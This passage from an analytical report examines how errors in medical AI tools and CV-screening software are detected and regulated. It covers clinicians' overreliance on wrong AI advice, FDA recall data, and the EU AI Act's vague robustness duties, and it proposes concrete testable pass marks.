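Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alarm can mute the correct alert that would have followed. Wong and colleagues still recommend muting because it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though they accept that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. The Boston hospitals used the general version of the model, so local training might have improved their results. Even so, a hospital should test the model with the muting rule it intends to use.

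The alert would have stayed in Category III of the IMDRF grid at both Michigan and Emory, before and during the pandemic. The category is a fair guide to how much an error could matter, but estimating the likelihood of an error requires local data.

### Clinicians as the back-up

People often defend fallible medical software on the grounds that a clinician makes the decision. Several experiments have tested this defence by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

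In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographic images alone, then saw an AI's verdict and a heat map of the image areas it was based on. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* is a pilot study that used short written cases, and most of its participants were nurses. On average, participants trusted wrong recommendations less, but they still accepted half of them. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have made them seem better at catching errors than they were.

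Specialists may be more resistant to wrong advice. The pilot contrasts its results with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and followed correct advice more than wrong advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that wrong advice still made the dermatologists significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

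The largest effect comes from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
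|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose an AI is wrong on 500 of 10,000 mammograms. If very experienced radiologists kept their usual error rate of 17.7% regardless of the AI's suggestion, they would also be wrong on about 89 of the 500. At the error rate found in the experiment when the suggestion was wrong, they would be wrong on about 273. For inexperienced radiologists, the number would rise from about 102 to 401. The AI and the radiologist who is supposed to catch its errors have a common cause of failure, because the radiologist sees the wrong suggestion before deciding.

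In machine safety, a check counts only if its detection rate is at least 60%. None of the three groups of radiologists reached that rate, so an engineer applying the rule would not count them as a back-up.

The figures may not apply directly to a real hospital, because the system was simulated, nobody's health depended on the answers, and few real products would be wrong 30% of the time. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Radiologists might check more carefully when a real patient could die, but they might also become less alert if the AI is wrong only once a month.

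The experiments weaken the case for rules that treat human review as lowering risk, as South Korea's guidelines generally do. Similarly, US device law has since 2016 exempted some decision-support software if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The law does not require evidence that professionals who can review a recommendation will catch its errors. In the breast-screening experiment, radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions even though screening is not an emergency.

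AI can still improve clinicians' overall results. The radiography participants gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice, so an AI that is usually right would help them on balance. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists' performance on subtle cases of collapsed lung improved by 42.6 points with AI. The paper also says that junior doctors tend to gain most from correct advice and are the most easily misled. A regulator can accept that AI and doctor together do better than either alone and still give the doctor little credit for catching the AI's mistakes.

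There is little evidence on which designs help. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer looks promising. The radiography study did this, and wrong advice did far less damage there than in the mammogram study, although the tasks and participants differed too much for a firm comparison. For sepsis alerts, Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse's bedside check or a team discussion could separate real cases from false alarms. Neither would help patients the model never flags.

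*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance on AI and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. Showing a doctor the three lab results that raised the score may therefore be more useful than adding a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

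### Detecting failures after release

US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE for reports on 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They also searched safety notices from 18 European countries.

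Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a published clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. This suggests that testing before release prevents some failures, but the link was uncertain after the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. Devices that combine software with hardware had a higher recall rate (12.1%) than software alone (2.1%).

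Among the 43 recalled devices, the most frequently reported problems were with how people used the device, which affected 12. Software faults affected 11, and wrong or unexpected output affected ten. A laboratory test of the model alone would probably have missed many of the problems with use.

The study's data also show a weakness in the reporting system. The researchers found no matching report or notice in either database for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so these sources gave no visible warning about roughly half of them. The search relied on device and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some matches.

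Reports also cannot show how often AI harms patients. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. These percentages are not rates of harm, because nobody knows how many times staff used the devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether MAUDE, which covers all medical devices, captures the problems specific to AI.

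Some errors are unlikely to be reported. If a radiologist accepts a wrong suggestion, the hospital may record it as the radiologist's mistake. If a sepsis model misses a case, staff see no alert that they could report as wrong. The Michigan researchers found the 1,709 missed cases by comparing scores with patient records, and incident reports would probably never have revealed them.

Regulators have therefore begun to ask for monitoring that does not depend on someone noticing an incident. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that manufacturers of AI devices describe how they will track performance after release and respond if it declines. In 2014, IMDRF had recommended that manufacturers monitor software for errors automatically. It also warned that hospitals may be using different versions of the software, because users often have to install updates themselves.

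A software update can make a tested device behave differently. Updates are common, and *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

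For a sepsis model, such a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for each hospital if, on that hospital's records, the new version detects at least as many cases without more false alarms. This is close to a testable requirement, because the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before it sees the result. But the plan covers only changes to the software. In April 2020, Michigan's patients changed while the software stayed the same, and only monitoring could have shown that.

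Manufacturers also have new guidance on applying ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. DIN's *CEN ISO/TS 24971-2* (2026), a catalogue entry from Germany's standards body, lists the document, dated June 2026. ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and collect information once the device is in use. An American guide applied the standard to machine learning in 2023, so the main advance is that the new guidance is international. ISO 14971 leaves each manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable, and guidance on applying it does not set a common limit.

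### A requirement that can be tested, and one that resists it

Local validation can be a testable requirement. For a sepsis alert, it might read:

> Before a hospital switches on the sepsis alert, the supplier shall run the model there, with its output hidden from staff, until 200 patients have developed sepsis. The model shall flag at least 132 of them before anyone orders antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. It shall flag no more than five other patients for each one it flags correctly. The test shall use the hospital's intended alert threshold and muting rule.

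A model that really catches only 60% would flag at least 132 of 200 cases less than 5% of the time. A pass therefore gives 95% confidence that the model catches more than 60%. Michigan, which had 1,345 cases in four months in the 2026 study, could finish the test in under three weeks. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month, 3% of whom develop sepsis, would need about seven months. Separate tests for intensive care would take longer.

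Michigan would have exceeded the limit on false alarms. On the slightly easier task of flagging patients before they met the definition of sepsis, the second version produced 6.7 false alarms per correct one there, compared with between 2.8 and four at the other three health systems. Michigan could raise its threshold to reduce the false alarms, but would then miss more cases.

A model that passes the test may still miss almost two in five patients. The test is also harder to repeat once the alert is live, because alerts affect when doctors order the medical tests and drugs used to define a case.

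Effective human oversight is much harder to test. The AI Act's human oversight duty includes helping people stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. An inspector can check that a screen has an override button and that staff have attended a course, but neither shows that a tired doctor will reject a wrong suggestion.

The obvious way to measure how well staff detect AI errors is to plant errors and count how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. A hospital could add old mammograms with known diagnoses to a radiologist's daily work, attach wrong AI suggestions to them, and reveal the answer before anyone acts on it. It would also have to count how often the radiologist rejects correct suggestions, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

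Such a test would be useful, but it would be hard to turn its result into a pass mark for a product. If a real AI is wrong once in 1,000 images, a radiologist who reads 50 images a day would meet one error a month, and 200 errors would take more than 16 years. The hospital would therefore have to plant errors far more often than they occur, which would make the staff more alert than usual. The result would also depend on the radiologists, their workload and the hour of the day. A provider could pass the test at a well-staffed clinic and then sell the same software to a hospital where one doctor reads twice as many images at night.

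## Article 15 of the AI Act: writing a test for resilience

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act does not define resilience or set a sufficient level, so it gives providers no pass mark like the one a hospital and its supplier can agree on for a sepsis alert. Work on a separate European standard for robustness began only in August 2026.

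Software that screens job applications is a hard case for Article 15. The Act lists it as high-risk, and its errors can deprive people of jobs without anybody noticing. It also has no obvious safe state, because applicants can lose out whether it goes wrong or stops.

### What the text requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, resilience covers faults in the system and its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take "technical and organisational measures" to achieve it.

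The next sentence is weaker, since it says only that a provider "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include back-up or fail-safe plans. So a provider doesn't break the law merely by having no back-up. But it would still have to show that its system is as resilient as possible, which is difficult if competing products have a back-up that works.

Article 15(4) also requires providers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, or reduce it as far as possible, in systems that keep learning during use. For example, a CV screener that learns from the performance of the people an employer hires gets no information about the good applicants it rejected, so it can keep making the same mistake.

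Recital 75 is closer to something a tester could use, although recitals explain the law and are not strictly binding. As published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it suggests mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it meets certain anomalies or runs outside "certain predetermined boundaries". If a provider states that its software handles CVs in English and German, a tester can submit one in Polish and check whether the software stops. If a provider claims that its software handles every language, there is no such boundary, but the software must work well in all of them.

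The recital uses "fail-safe plans" to mean this kind of interruption, but Article 15(4) lists them as a form of redundancy. A provider could therefore present a mechanism that only stops the system as its redundancy, even if the employer would have nobody to read the CVs once the system stopped.

### Which duties contain something measurable?

Five other articles deal with errors. Providers must test a system (Article 9), design it so that people can stop it (14), correct it if it breaks the rules (20), monitor it after sale (72) and report serious incidents (73).

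| Provision | What somebody could measure | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1): "appropriate" robustness, consistent throughout the lifecycle | Change in performance over time | Metric, level and interval |
| 15(3): accuracy figures in the instructions | Whether a new test gives the same figures | Minimum accuracy |
| 15(4): "as resilient as possible" | Nothing, until somebody names a fault and a tolerable effect | Both of these |
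| 15(4): redundancy | Whether a back-up exists and works | Whether to have one |
| Recital 75: interruption outside set boundaries | Whether the system stops when a tester crosses a boundary | The boundaries and the time allowed |
| 9: tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | Whether the system meets the thresholds | The metrics and thresholds |
| 14: a stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | Whether the system stops, and how fast | The time allowed, and which state is safe |
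| 20: immediate correction | Days from discovery to correction | How many days count as immediate |
| 72: collection and analysis of performance data | Whether the provider does this | Which data, how often, and which results require action |
| 73: incident reports | Days from discovery to report | Nothing; the limit is generally 15 days, ten after a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

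Article 9 is the most useful of these for writing a test because it requires a provider to set the pass mark before testing, though it does not stop the provider from setting a low one.

Article 73 is the only provision in the table that sets its own figures, but these are deadlines that apply only to serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, repeats it almost word for word. A CV screener that illegally rejects women would probably meet this definition, but one that loses the second page of every tenth CV might not, however many people miss out on a job as a result.

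Article 20 deals only with the system, so a provider that repairs a faulty screener complies even if nobody contacts the applicants whom the screener wrongly rejected. Article 86 gives those applicants a right to an explanation from the employer, but they would need to suspect a problem before asking for one.

The July 2026 amendment made monitoring after sale more flexible by dropping a planned compulsory monitoring template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for CV screeners.

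### "Appropriate" or "as resilient as possible"?

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which sounds less demanding than being "as resilient as possible". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, treat "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as its meaning for robustness. A provider must therefore aim for a high level of robustness, but it also has to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art and balance robustness against other requirements. It may leave an acceptable residual risk, and it must review the level regularly because the state of the art changes.

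This reading is plausible and suggests a test by comparison. If three CV screeners catch 95% of badly scanned CVs and a fourth catches 70%, the fourth is probably not as resilient as possible. But a regulator could compare them fairly only by giving all four the same scans, and the Act provides no common set. A comparison would also set a low standard in an industry where every product is poor.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act treats unintended errors as a matter of robustness and deliberate interference as a matter of cybersecurity. Against deliberate interference, a system need only be "resilient", perhaps because providers have less control over attackers. In a CV screener, an error and an attack can look much the same. An applicant might hide white text in a CV to raise its score, or a scanner might accidentally leave an invisible layer of garbled text in the file. One check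 for invisible text could catch both, so there is little reason to test the screener's handling of such text to two standards.

The choice of metric matters more. Engineers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and disturbed inputs, and the Act lets the provider choose the metric for accuracy. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may appear more robust under some metrics than others. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified:

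| | Clean CVs | Badly scanned CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants put forward | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants put forward | 50 of 950 | 25 of 950 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The screener puts forward 90% of qualified applicants when their CVs are clean, but only 40% when they are badly scanned. It still appears perfectly robust by overall accuracy, which stays the same because the screener also puts forward fewer unqualified applicants when the scans are bad.

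The duty to perform "consistently" has a similar problem. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance, meaning that results stay close to their average, could count as consistency. Suppose one screener puts forward 90% of qualified applicants in January and loses a percentage point each month, ending the year at 79%. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 3.5 points. Another alternates between 86% and 94%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. By this measure, the declining screener is more consistent. A minimum for every month would be simpler and would catch the decline.

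Nolte and colleagues also interpret Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, followed by a combined result, though they accept that components may depend on one another. Separate tests help to locate a fault, but they can miss one that arises between components. For example, if the text reader drops a column of job history, the scoring model may still score the remaining text correctly. Both components could then pass their own tests while the system rejects somebody with ten years' experience. The pass mark should therefore probably apply to the whole chain, from the uploaded file to the decision.

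They leave most of the missing detail, including how to choose metrics and how much consistency to require, to technical standards and Commission guidelines.

### Different tests for different uses

A general standard may not supply that detail. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A provider has to specify what must stay stable ("robustness of what") and what the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

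Systems need different metrics when they can tolerate different kinds of error. For example, a filter that selects videos for children should let very little harmful material through, even if it blocks some acceptable videos. The operator of a system that detects shoplifters might accept false alarms to catch most thieves.

Tamponi and colleagues also compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers used six kinds of deliberate image manipulation to test software that detects kidney cancer. In the other, researchers trained software on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it could still recognise signs of tuberculosis in American X-rays. The comparison shows how much tests can vary, but not that each system needs only one kind of test. A hospital would also want to know whether the cancer software is vulnerable to ordinary differences between laboratories.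 The two teams may have been interested in different questions.

The framework works well for a CV screener:

- **Of what:** the share of qualified applicants whom the system puts forward, overall and in each group of applicants.
- **To what:** misread digits, unusual job titles, lost columns and missing pages.
- **Use:** a supermarket chain may receive phone photos of paper CVs, while a law firm receives mostly tidy PDFs.
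- **Model:** a keyword filter may miss a synonym that a language model understands, but a language model may follow instructions hidden in a CV.

To put this into practice, Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General standards would set common principles and terms, and standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, where providers could propose new methods without waiting years for a revised standard. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments that national authorities supervise.

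A shared list of faults would make it harder for a provider to test only the ones its product handles well. But providers' contributions to the repository would be "only informative", so following a new method would not bring a presumption of compliance. Providers would also have a reason to propose tests that their own products pass. The paper calls for an exhaustive list of disturbances in each domain, yet it accepts that nobody can realistically identify every risk.

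The proposal also leaves the thresholds open. A standard for recruitment systems could list the faults to test and the number of trials to run, but how many qualified people an employer may wrongly reject is not a technical question.

### The missing standard

In 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the AI standards by 30 April 2025. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission asked for concrete, verifiable specifications, including test procedures. Where a standard could not cover every purpose, it had to at least give providers a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. The Commission issued an amended request in 2025, after the Act became law.

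The main standards relevant to errors have reached different stages:

| Standard | Subject | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published by July 2026; in the Official Journal since October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
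| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in July 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The quality management standard became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". That is true of Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, but much less so of Article 15, because a company can plan, approve and record a test very well and still set the pass mark far too low.

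The draft on risk management is more relevant to pass marks. It has chapters on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and the evaluation of residual risk. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so each provider would decide for itself how much residual risk is acceptable.

Robustness was originally expected to fall under a broader standard on trustworthiness, which the committee has divided into parts. The risk management draft still refers to a single Part 1 on logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité listed these three topics as separate parts and listed no part on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, then showed a Part 5 on robustness, begun on 4 August. It is unclear whether the committee has since produced a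 draft.

Even a fairly quick process would leave little time. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a Slovenian edition of the quality management draft dated January 2026, which means the standard took at least nine months to get from public draft to the Official Journal. At the same pace, a draft on robustness would need to appear by about February 2027 to be ready when the duties begin for CV screeners that December.

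The European Union postponed the high-risk duties, arguing that the lack of standards, common specifications and other guidance would jeopardise the duties' introduction and raise costs too much to justify keeping the original date. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the duties could legally have begun without them. But each provider would then have had to work out its own way to prove compliance, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same proof differently.

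Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only bought itself more time. This criticism is fair for Article 15(4), because a later date does not clarify "as resilient as possible". The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

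### A test for a CV screener

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a vacancy. The software extracts the text from each CV, scores it against the job description, sends the best to a recruiter and rejects the rest. A requirement for detecting errors and handing over to a person could read:

> Testers shall introduce each of five faults into 300 CVs: a lost column, a missing page, garbled text, misread dates and a language outside the stated range. For each fault, the system shall flag at least 292 of the 300 CVs within one minute. It shall flag no more than 50 of 1,000 undamaged CVs. It shall not reject anyone whose CV it has flagged. A recruiter shall read the original of each flagged CV, without seeing a score, within two working days.

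The system is expected to detect each fault at least 95% of the time. A system with a true rate of exactly 95% would detect at least 292 out of 300 only about 3% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is higher. The provider would need to aim well above 95%, because even a system with a true rate of 98% would pass each part 85% of the time and all five less than half the time.

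The limit on false alarms keeps the extra reading manageable. If 3% of the 2,000 CVs are damaged and the system only just meets both limits, it flags 57 of the 60 damaged CVs and 97 undamaged ones. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each needs almost eight hours to read them all. Hiding the score keeps it from swaying the recruiter. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions swayed the radiologists.

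Three damaged CVs per vacancy still get through, so across 500 vacancies a year the system would misread 1,500 people's applications. If one applicant in 20 is qualified, about 75 qualified people could lose a fair chance at a job.

A second requirement could cover larger failures and correction:

> If the system flags more than 10% of a day's CVs, it shall stop scoring and hold every undecided application. Each month, recruiters shall read a random sample of 200 rejected applications. If they find a fault that the system missed, the employer and provider shall, within ten working days, recheck every CV the fault may have affected. The employer shall tell each wrongly rejected applicant and reconsider them for the same job or, if that job is filled, for the next similar one.

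If an undetected fault affects 1% of rejections, a sample of 200 rejections has an 87% chance of including at least one case. The employer must keep the original CVs long enough to recheck them, although data protection law limits how long it may keep them. Offering a wrongly rejected applicant the next job is an imperfect remedy, since the applicant may have accepted worse work by then or there may be no similar vacancy for years.

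The Act supplies none of the numbers in these two requirements:

| Number | Nearest wording in the Act | Who would have to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Five faults | "Errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Provider, or a future recruitment standard |
| 95% detection | "As resilient as possible" | Provider, under its own criteria for acceptable risk |
| 300 trials and 95% confidence | "Probabilistic thresholds" | Provider, or a future standard on testing |
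| 5% false alarms | None | Provider and employer, since the employer pays for the extra reading |
| One minute to flag a CV | None | Provider |
| Two days for a recruiter to read it | None | Employer |
| Stop at 10% flagged | "Predetermined boundaries" | Provider |
| Monthly sample of 200 | Duty to monitor after sale | Provider, with data from the employer |
| Ten days to recheck | "Immediately", but only for correcting the system | Employer and provider |

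Article 13 would make a provider disclose some of its choices, because the instructions must state the levels of accuracy and robustness that tests have shown. An employer could use these levels to compare products, or complain if its own results were worse, but applicants would not normally see the instructions.

The requirements deal only with damaged or misread CVs. A model that scores men higher because they are men would pass if it flagged enough missing pages. Testers could detect this bias by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. Providers could also tune their software to catch the five listed faults and little else, so an outside tester should add a few faults without announcing them.

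### When stopping also does harm

Under Article 14, people must be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state. For a robot arm, cutting the power usually achieves this. When a CV screener stops, however, 2,000 applicants wait, and the job may go to someone whose application the system processed before the fault appeared.

The employer has three main options. Recruiters could read all the CVs, but at three minutes each this would take 100 hours. The software could continue with fewer functions, for instance sorting CVs by date and location but not scoring them. Or the employer could hold every application and delay the closing date.

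The choice should depend on how much harm each option does and whether somebody can undo it. Suppose a fault makes the screener wrongly reject ten of the 100 qualified applicants. If it keeps running, those ten lose their chance at the job, and nobody can fully restore that chance once the employer fills the position. A three-day pause delays everyone, but probably few people would lose the job because of it. For temporary work that starts tomorrow, however, all the applicants could lose the job during a three-day pause, so it may be better to let the software put people forward but not reject anyone.

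A safe state can therefore stop being safe after a while. For an emergency line, a few seconds without a working queue may be too long. A benefits office can suspend decisions for weeks if it keeps paying existing claimants. For a CV screener, a provider could define a safe state that lasts up to five working days, during which the software rejects nobody and the employer fills no vacancy while any application is on hold. After that, recruiters would have to take over. Testers could check this by stopping the software halfway through a recruitment round and looking for applications whose status changes. The Act does not set a time limit for a safe state or require an assessment of whom the stop itself might harm.

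### Who should choose the numbers?

There is a good case for keeping the Act vague. The same article applies to medical devices, exam software and CV screeners, and no single detection rate would suit them all. A fixed number could also become outdated. If the law required 95% detection and technology later made 99.9% easy, a provider could still stop at 95%. The requirement to be "as resilient as possible" gets stricter as the state of the art improves. Standards can supply the details, and committees should be able to revise them more easily than legislators can change a law.

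The argument depends on the standards being specific and on time. So far the standard on robustness is missing, and the draft on risk management would let the provider set the acceptable level of risk. For most uses on the high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an independent body. A company selling a CV screener could therefore decide how many qualified people the screener may wrongly reject, design the test and declare that the screener has passed. National authorities can challenge the company's criteria later, but they have no official figure to compare them with.

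Leaving the choice to a standards committee raises a different objection. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman, the group was concerned that the committee's membership and minutes were not public and that big technology companies dominated its work. The group wanted rules on openness and balance like those for the Commission's expert groups.

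In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final standards against the law. Its officials attend meetings as observers, and the standards bodies report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. But the Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity and said that it was "not empowered to interfere" in technical content if a standard met the legal requirements. The European Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard after the Commission has published a reference to it.

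Other groups do take part. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, has contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, however, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

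The Commission's distinction between legal requirements and technical content works for many questions. Engineers are well placed to decide how to simulate a bad scan or how many trials a test needs. But setting a maximum rate of wrongful rejection means judging how to share harm between applicants and employers, even if the rate appears in a technical standard. Applicants may not be able to read the standard, because copyright restricts access to standards.

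It would be better for standards committees to define the faults and methods, and for a publicly accountable body to set the maximum rates of harm. Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications under certain conditions when suitable standards are missing. The Commission could use them to set a minimum detection rate for recruitment software and review that rate every two years as the technology improves. The main drawback is that officials may know less than providers about what is achievable, so they could publish trial results from several products before setting the minimum.
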